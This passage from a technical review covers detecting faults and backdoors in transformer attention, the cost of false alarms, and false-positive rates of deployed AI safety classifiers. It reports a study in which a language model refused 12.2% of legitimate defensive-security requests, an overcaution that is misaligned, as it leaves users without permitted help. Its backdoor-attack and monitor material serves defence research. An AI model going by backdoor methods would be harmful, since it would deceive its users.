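- **Padding.** Some code gives masked tokens a very large negative score instead of minus infinity. If every token in a padding row has the same score, the softmax spreads the weight evenly over all of them. This is harmless if the program later discards the row, so the check should skip it.

Each check covers only the property it tests. If a programmer forgets to divide by √d_k, masked tokens still get no attention weight, and the cached and full runs agree because both contain the error. Finding it requires another check, such as comparing the scores with those from a separately written implementation. None of these checks detects backdoors or learned biases, because the code computes attention correctly and the problem lies in the learned parameters.

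The engineer also has to get the specification right. In their taxonomy, Jahan and colleagues describe dropout after the softmax as a common error, but in their later benchmark they inject dropout before the softmax as a fault. BERT's standard code applies dropout after the softmax, so a check based on the taxonomy would flag every correct copy of BERT.

### Checksums for hardware errors

Correct code can still give a wrong result if a processor makes an arithmetic error. In *ATTNChecker*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a tool that finds and corrects such errors during training. They focus on values that become infinite, nearly infinite or "not a number" (NaN). NaN is the result of an invalid operation, such as dividing infinity by infinity.

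An infinite number in one query corrupts one row of the attention map, but an infinite number in one key can corrupt every row, because every row uses that key. In BERT, a single infinite number in the queries, keys or values always made further training impossible.

ATTNChecker detects errors with checksums. When a computer multiplies two matrices, the column sums of the first matrix times the second matrix should equal the column sums of the result. For example,

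$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&12\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix has column sums of 4 and 6. Multiplying (4, 6) by the second matrix gives (14, 18), which matches the column sums of the result. If a hardware error turns the 12 into 112, the second column adds up to 118 instead of 18, so the difference is −100.

A second checksum finds the row by multiplying the first row by 1 and the second by 2 before adding. It should give 30 for the second column but gives 230, a difference of −200. Dividing −200 by −100 gives 2, so the error is in the second row. Adding −100 to 112 restores the correct value.

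This arithmetic fails for infinite values and NaN because the differences also become infinite or invalid. In these cases, ATTNChecker searches the column for the bad entry and reconstructs it from the checksum and the remaining entries. It treats a value above 10¹⁰ as nearly infinite and uses a second threshold of 10⁵ to choose how to correct an error. Liang and colleagues set both thresholds empirically.

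ATTNChecker detected and corrected every error injected in tests on four language models, which covered about 5,000 positions in each output matrix. It made the attention computation about 11% slower and a whole training step about 7% slower. Correcting an error added less than 10% to the time for the step, compared with more than 200% for reloading a saved copy of the model and repeating the step.

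Like the specification checks, the checksums need no labels and are not affected by unusual text, but Liang and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for clean runs. Even a very low rate could matter, because they expect only 13 to 20 errors of each type in 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In an example output supplied with their code, the training loss is 0.5106 both with and without the tool, but the example covers only one step. A false alarm caused by rounding would probably do little harm, because the correction would be about the size of the rounding error.

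The tool uses checksums to detect errors the processor makes when multiplying matrices, but it can't detect programming mistakes that supply the wrong matrices. If a programmer swapped the queries and keys, for example, every checksum would still match. The checksums also don't cover the softmax, but matrix multiplication accounts for more than 99% of the work in attention.

### Limits on attention scores

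Attention scores can also become too large during training without any hardware error. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes a "MaxLogit explosion" that can occur with *Muon*, a method for updating a model's weights. The largest score before the softmax grows steadily, which concentrates attention on too few tokens and causes sudden jumps in the gradients.

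The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a safeguard called QK-Clip for its large language model Kimi K2. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) explains that QK-Clip measures the largest score *S* in each attention head and rescales the head's query and key weights if *S* exceeds a limit τ. Multiplying both sets of weights by √(τ/S) brings the largest score back to τ.

With a score of 400 and a limit of 100, both sets of weights shrink by half and every score in the head falls to a quarter of its value. A token that previously scored 8 higher than another now scores only 2 higher, so its attention weight falls from about 2,981 times the other token's to about 7.4 times. This changes how the head processes every later input, whereas an AtPatch repair affects one input.

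QK-Clip can work well when scores really are growing out of control. *DriveZero* (2026) reports a test on a driving model, with scores limited to 1,000. The largest score stayed at 995, and the jumps in training loss disappeared. The model also became easier to run in half precision, with an average error of 0.004 compared with full precision. Normalising the queries and keys instead gave an error of 0.032 and a largest score of 5,125.

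The same kind of limit can produce false alarms in a healthy model. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores for every head on 24 prompts. A limit of 100 would have rescaled about 27 heads, but these were attention-sink heads whose scores were large by design. The largest score in the model stayed within 1% of its original value during fine-tuning, so the scores were not exploding and did not need rescaling.

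The researchers instead gave each head its own limit, 1.1 times the largest score it reached in the first ten steps. This simple form of clean-reference detection accepts heads that start with high scores. It could still flag harmless growth, since the scores of the largest heads rose by up to 13–20%.

Clipping was harmful when the researchers combined it with their own training method, which guides updates using the difference between two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. Multiplying one head's query weights by 0.90 in the student created a difference equal to 1.9% of the weight matrix's size, compared with 0.1–0.3% from learning. Scaling the teacher's weights in the same way removed this artificial difference.

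Scores above the limit are also not necessarily rare. In a comparison in *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), the largest score fluctuated near the limit under QK-Clip, and the gradients had more large jumps than with normalisation. QK-Clip seems to adjust the score regularly to keep it in range, rather than act only when something is wrong. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) notes that tracking the largest score efficiently requires custom attention code.

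Attention scores are only one possible cause of unstable training. In tests on a small language model, *Musec* (2026) found that training failed at the highest learning rate both with Muon alone and with MuonClip, which combines Muon with QK-Clip.

Even when an alarm is correct, the outcome depends on the response. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* compares several responses to the same alarm at the same point in training, after low-precision arithmetic had begun to destabilise attention. Clipping the queries and keys restored healthy training in both runs, which ended with losses of 3.67 and 3.70. An adjustment inside the softmax did not, and those runs ended at 6.45 and 8.07.

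## What unnecessary interventions cost

An unnecessary patch can leave the model's answer unchanged or ruin it, depending on how much the model relied on the attention that the patch altered. An engineer can learn little about this reliance from a flag alone.

### Random patches in AtPatch

Weng and colleagues ran one test in which most patches were unnecessary. They replaced AtPatch's trained detector with a random selector that picked one to three columns in every attention map, and left the rest of the tool unchanged.

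On clean images, random patches lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model with the BadNets backdoor by about 3.1 percentage points, from 81.74% to 78.65%. With the trained detector, accuracy was 81.92%. Random patches also gave little protection against backdoors. In the digit model with the Hidden attack, 89.3% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 0.9% under the trained detector. On the census data, random patches roughly halved the share of predictions that changed with age, from 19.04% to 9.6%. This may be because a personal record has few fields, so a random choice often includes the age column.

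The 3.1-point loss in accuracy could overstate the harm from false alarms, because the selector altered maps in every layer, whereas a false alarm may affect only one. It could also understate the harm, because a label-free detector would pick unusual columns, and a patch changes those more than it changes most random ones. Accuracy also shows only the net effect of spoiled and corrected answers, so the patches may have spoiled more answers than the loss suggests.

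These results help explain why AtPatch's own false alarms did not lower accuracy. If patching every clean image lowers accuracy by 3.1 points, patching a random 8.2% of them should lower it by about 0.25 points, a loss small enough that a few lucky corrections could offset it.

Needless patches also take time. The model needs 0.5 ms to process an input. Checking the attention maps adds 0.1 ms if AtPatch finds nothing, and checking and patching together add 0.8 ms. If AtPatch patches a share φ of inputs, the average time in milliseconds is

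$$0.5+0.1+0.7\varphi$$

This is 0.66 ms when φ is 8.2% and 1.05 ms when φ is 64%, the share of healthy inputs flagged in the earlier example with 12 independent layers. Weng and colleagues expect the delay to be minimal in practice because most inputs are clean, but this assumes that the detector leaves most clean inputs unflagged.

### Removing attention sinks

Some healthy columns matter far more than a randomly chosen one. Xiao and colleagues found this when they tried to save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens in a language model's cache. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that the method works until the first few tokens drop out, when perplexity jumps by orders of magnitude. Keeping four initial tokens prevents the jump.

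*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tested this more directly by masking the strongest sinks in each head and layer so that they received no weight. Masking a single sink severely damaged Llama-3.1-8B, which writes one token at a time. Three diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens in parallel over repeated steps, lost only a little performance and remained competitive even with ten sinks masked. The researchers suggest that parallel processing gives information other routes through the model. Acting on the same false alarm could therefore do much more harm in one kind of language model than in another.

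The damage can also differ between two sinks in the same model. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) examines models that combine language with sound and video, and identifies sinks by two criteria, one developed for language models and the other for vision-language models. The researchers disabled the entries of a token's vector that are associated with sinks. Performance dropped severely when they did this to the token that met the language-model criterion, but stayed close to normal when they did it to tokens that met only the vision-language criterion. A monitor that treated both kinds of token alike could not predict which false alarms would be harmful to act on.

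If the healthy reference came from the same model, a patch like AtPatch's would give the attention sink's column its usual weight and so leave the sink in place. The danger of removing the sink is greater if the engineer sets the flagged column to zero or uses a reference from a model or text format in which the first token receives little weight.

### Removing heads

Removing a sink token may harm a model even if removing some of the heads that attend to it does not. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that some heads that attend mainly to the beginning-of-sequence token may be expendable.

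Removing a single head usually seems to have little effect, but in rare cases the effect is severe. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Removing one head that the researchers had singled out cut a model's accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6%. In a second model, with 7 billion parameters, removing the equivalent head cut accuracy from 68.8% to 1.4%.

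The researchers also removed six random heads from early layers, one at a time. Five of the removals each changed accuracy by less than 5 points, but the sixth, in the larger model, lowered it by 45.4 points. The average loss for the three random heads in that model was 14.9 points, which isn't close to the result for any of them. The researchers draw no conclusion from so few heads. They note that the model may have lost its answer format rather than its ability to reason, but either failure would harm a user who needs an answer.

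Removing many heads at once is riskier. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that random removal cut GPT-2-XL's accuracy on LAMBADA, a language benchmark, from 61% to 20%, while removing heads the researchers had identified as redundant largely preserved performance. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing a few heads with an unusually strong estimated influence on the answer raised accuracy, but accuracy collapsed once the researchers zeroed between 100 and 400 of these heads, depending on the model and task.

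Zeroing a head is a larger change than patching one of its columns, so these figures don't directly measure the harm from a false alarm. They are still some evidence that the harm may not grow in proportion to the number of patches. One false alarm on each of 200 inputs could do much less damage than 200 false alarms on a single input. A detector that examines heads separately could plausibly raise that many on one input, because an unfamiliar language or text format could make hundreds of heads look abnormal at once.

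### False alarms in deployed systems

Companies that run language models use automated monitors to detect dangerous requests and replies, and some have published figures on false alarms. These false alarms have similar consequences for users and engineers to those from an attention detector, because in both cases a program interferes with a model that was working properly. However, the monitors' error rates do not predict an attention detector's, because the monitors do not detect abnormal attention.

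#### Refused and rerouted requests

The AI company Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original version increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the rise in refusals on real traffic as not statistically significant, so the 0.38 figure is uncertain.

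*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the newer version on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system records its decisions without enforcing them. The classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system, but the paper also lists a rate of 0.073% for a last-generation system, and the drop from that rate is only about a third.

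OpenAI has used a milder response for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers send suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. The company acknowledges that legitimate work may be rerouted by mistake and expects the measure to affect a very small portion of traffic, but gives no measured rate. The developer still gets an answer, though possibly a worse one, and could waste time trying to work out why if the switch were hidden. OpenAI says that the name of the responding model appears in request logs.

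#### Who bears the cost

False alarms can repeatedly affect the same people. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that student teams made to a language model while defending computer systems in a competition. All were legitimate, but the model refused 12.2% of them. It refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. The model was 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests that contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload".

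The model itself refused these requests, without a separate monitor. An attention detector could have the same problem if its healthy reference contained few examples from some group of users. Suppose that 2% of inputs are in an uncommon language, and that the detector wrongly flags 40% of them but only 0.2% of the others. The overall false-positive rate would be only about 1%, but people who write in that language would have two in five of their inputs patched needlessly.

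#### Rollbacks and engineers' time

A change to a monitor can also cause a sudden rise in false alarms. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a post on a developer's personal blog, reports that after an update on 9 July 2026, the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's coding tool Codex mistook ordinary uploads of code to private repositories for data theft. According to the post, OpenAI restored the old version four days later. This is one developer's account, but it shows why engineers should test a new detector on healthy inputs before letting it block anything.

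Investigating flags also takes time. In the earlier example with one defective map in 1,000, the detector flagged 8,292 of 100,000 maps, but only 100 of the flagged maps were defective. At two minutes per flag, an engineer would need about 276 hours to review them all, and most people would stop reading carefully long before finishing. Axelsson noted that operators tend to lose trust once half the warnings are false, and here almost 99% are. An engineer who learns to dismiss the alarm may also dismiss real defects, so the recall of the whole system can fall while the detector's recall stays at 100%.

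### When a patch is worth the damage

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged input is defective, which is the detector's precision if the engineer knows nothing else about the input. Let *B* be the harm that a patch avoids on a defective input, and *C* the damage it does to a healthy one. Patching is worthwhile on average when

$$pB>(1-p)C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{B}{C}>\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The right-hand side is the number of false alarms for each correct flag. For the CIFAR-10 detector, it depends on the base rate as follows:

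| Share of maps that are defective | Precision | Harm avoided must exceed damage by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 92% | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 58% | 0.74 |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 8.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% | 82 |

In the last row, the detector raises about 82 false alarms for every defect it finds, so the benefit of fixing one defect has to outweigh the damage from 82 needless patches. For a common defect such as bias by age in the census data, the earlier estimate of precision was 85%, so patching is worthwhile if the harm avoided by a correct patch is at least 0.18 times the damage done by a needless one.

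*B* is smaller than the full harm of the defect if the patch sometimes fails. A patch that works half the time doubles the required factor, so in the last row the defect would have to be 164 times as harmful as a needless patch. Checking each flag also has a cost *k*, such as computing time or an engineer's attention, whether the flag is right or wrong. With this included, the condition becomes

$$pB>(1-p)C+k$$

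#### An example from AtPatch's results

The CIFAR-10 results give a rough estimate of *B*/*C* if every wrong answer counts equally. AtPatch lowered the attack success rate from 96.0% to 0.6%, so patching a triggered image prevents about 0.954 wrong answers, assuming the model answers correctly once the attack fails. The random patches caused about 0.031 extra wrong answers per clean image. If a false alarm causes as many, *B*/*C* is about 31.

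Patching is then worthwhile when precision is above 3.1%. Precision exceeds that threshold if one map in 100 is defective, but not if one in 1,000 is. At the lower rate, patching would still be worthwhile if a successful attack were at least 2.7 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. That seems likely, because the attacker chooses which wrong answer is given.

The conclusion changes if false alarms lead to patching something essential, like the attention sink in Llama-3.1-8B. If every unnecessary patch spoiled an answer that would have been correct, more than half of all flags would have to be right for patching to be worthwhile. An engineer therefore needs to estimate the damage from patching the columns the detector flags, and patching random columns may give a poor estimate.

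If the detector's probabilities are accurate, AtPatch's threshold of 0.1 is best when fixing a real defect prevents nine times as much harm as an unnecessary fix causes. Weng and colleagues did not assign weights to missed defects and unnecessary fixes when they chose this threshold. If defects are rarer in a developer's inputs than in the training data, the developer would have to lower the estimated probabilities before applying the threshold.

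#### Very harmful defects

Low precision can be acceptable when the harm avoided is great enough. Suppose that one query in 100,000 really asks for help with a weapon and that Anthropic's classifiers catch every such query. With a refusal rate of 0.05%, they would refuse 500 queries in a million, 10 of them correctly and 490 by mistake. To justify those mistakes, the harm avoided by each correct refusal would have to be at least 49 times the harm of refusing a harmless question. Few would dispute that a weapon that could kill many people meets this threshold.

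Most defects in attention are less extreme. A backdoor that makes a film review look positive does little harm in any one case, but the same backdoor could do a lot of harm in a system that approves payments. The rule can therefore lead to different decisions for the same detector and defect in two products.

### Cheaper responses to a flag

Even if an engineer can't improve the detector, they can reduce the damage from each false alarm. A flag can trigger a log entry, another automatic check or a human decision before anything changes the model's answer.

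#### Logging

Logging a flag does not harm a healthy input, but it leaves a defective one unrepaired. Logging suits a coding error that affects many inputs, because an engineer can study the log and fix the code, but it is a poor defence against a backdoor that an attacker needs to use only once.

Developers can also use logging to test a detector before giving it any control. Anthropic measured its classifiers' refusal rate on real traffic through a shadow deployment. A developer could do the same with an attention detector, recording how many inputs it would have patched. The log would give the number of flagged inputs, but someone would have to label a sample of them to estimate how many flags were correct.

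#### A second check

The new Anthropic system has two stages. A classifier that uses little compute, called a probe, scores the model's internal activations in every exchange. When that score passes a threshold, a second classifier scores the exchange itself, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the second classifier's at 0.45.

In the month-long test, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, but the system refused only 0.05% of all traffic. The second stage cleared about 99% of the cases it received, and refusing everything the probe flagged would have meant 110 times as many refusals. The arrangement also used about one fortieth as much computation as running a single large classifier on every exchange, though part of that saving came from using components that need less computation.

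This is the strongest measured evidence for a staged response, but it comes from classifiers trained to recognise harmful content. The second stage could clear most cases because its builders knew what kind of harm to look for. A label-free attention detector has no definition of a defect, so its second check has to rely on something else.

#### Rerunning the input with a patch

The second check could be the comparison suggested earlier, a rerun with the flagged column set to zero or to its healthy average. If the answer stays the same, the engineer can simply log the flag. If *d* is the share of flagged defects whose answer changes and *h* is the share of false alarms whose answer changes, the precision among the changed cases is

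$$p'=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)h}$$

The zeroing test on the digit model, which stopped 97 of 100 attacks, suggests a *d* of 0.97. The value of *h* is much less certain. Zeroing other columns in the same images stopped an average of 0.7 attacks in 100, but the trigger in those images largely determined the answer. The random patches on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, so they changed at least 3.1% of answers. The share could be far higher for unusual columns in healthy inputs, and the last row of the table assumes 30%. All the rows start from the 8,292 flags in the earlier example and also assume two minutes of review per case.

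| False alarms whose answer changes | False alarms left | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rerun | 8,192 | 1.2% | 276 hours |
| 0.7% | 57 | 63% | 5 hours |
| 3.1% | 254 | 28% | 12 hours |
| 30% | 2,458 | 3.8% | 85 hours |

Rerunning could make human review practical because it produces a short list of inputs with two competing answers, though someone or something still has to choose between them. It doesn't make automatic patching any safer. The false alarms it removes are the ones where a patch would have changed nothing, so patching the remaining flags would do as much damage as patching every flag.

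A second run adds little computing time for a model like AtPatch's. If a normal run with detection takes 0.6 ms and a patched run takes another 1.3 ms, rerunning 8.3% of inputs with the patch raises the average time to about 0.71 ms. For a large language model, a second run could mean generating a whole second reply. The engineer would also have to switch off random sampling, because otherwise the two replies could differ even if the patch had no effect.

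#### Why a changed answer does not prove a defect

An answer can change because the patch removed something useful, such as the attention weight on "not" in "not very good". Similarly, the attention sink in Llama-3.1-8B is part of the model's normal operation, and masking it damages the output. In both cases the rerun shows that the column affects the output, but this is also true of a trigger, so the rerun can't be used to distinguish useful attention from a defect.

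Even an improvement after a fix is weak evidence of a defect. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) reports that removing a few carefully chosen heads raised the language model SmolLM3's arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5%. The same kind of method raised its accuracy on a programming test from 50.4% to 52.0%. The researchers had planted no defect in these heads. They searched for heads whose removal would help with a particular task, and the same heads may be useful for other tasks. An engineer who tries many patches will also find some that improve a small set of answers by luck.

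A control would make the rerun more informative. The researchers who removed single heads from two models on GSM8K say a proper test would compare the chosen head with 10 to 20 random heads from similar layers, and separately check whether the model still answers in the right format. An engineer could adapt this by patching several unflagged columns with similar weights, one at a time. If the answer changes every time, the input is probably sensitive to patches in general. If only the flagged column changes the answer, that column has a special role, but the role could be legitimate.

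An unchanged answer doesn't prove that an input is safe either; it means only that this patch would not help. When Lyu and colleagues removed every drifting head from backdoored BERT models, most attacks probably still worked.

#### Human review and weaker fallbacks

Reviewers can use information that a detector lacks, such as whether the answer makes sense and what will happen if it is wrong. Their time is best spent on cases where the two answers differ and the consequences are serious. OpenAI advises developers whose systems can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to check each proposed action against what the user has authorised. It recommends that the system deny unauthorised actions and pause ambiguous or high-risk ones until a person approves them, or block them if no review is available.

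That last rule limits the harm from real attacks but makes false alarms more disruptive, since legitimate work stops whenever reviewers are absent. A fallback can keep the work moving. For some requests involving cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI tells users that additional safety checks may take extra time, and lets them retry with a faster model that may be less capable. A developer who monitors attention could likewise send a flagged input to an older model that is unlikely to have the same defect. After a false alarm, the user would then get the older model's answer, which may be worse but is usually better than no answer.

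#### Reversible patches

If the system must act before anyone can review the case, it should use a patch that an engineer can undo. Switching off AtPatch restores normal processing from the next input, whereas a mistaken change to the weights, as in Fine-Pruning or QK-Clip, lasts until someone restores an earlier copy of the model.

Removing a patch does not reverse the effects it has already had. If a patched model wrongly rejects a payment, the customer is turned away before an engineer finds the false alarm. In a text-generating model, a patch that changes one word can change everything the model writes afterwards. The system can limit the harm by saving the unpatched answer next to the patched one, which lets a reviewer correct the decision and adds a labelled example of a false alarm for testing the detector.
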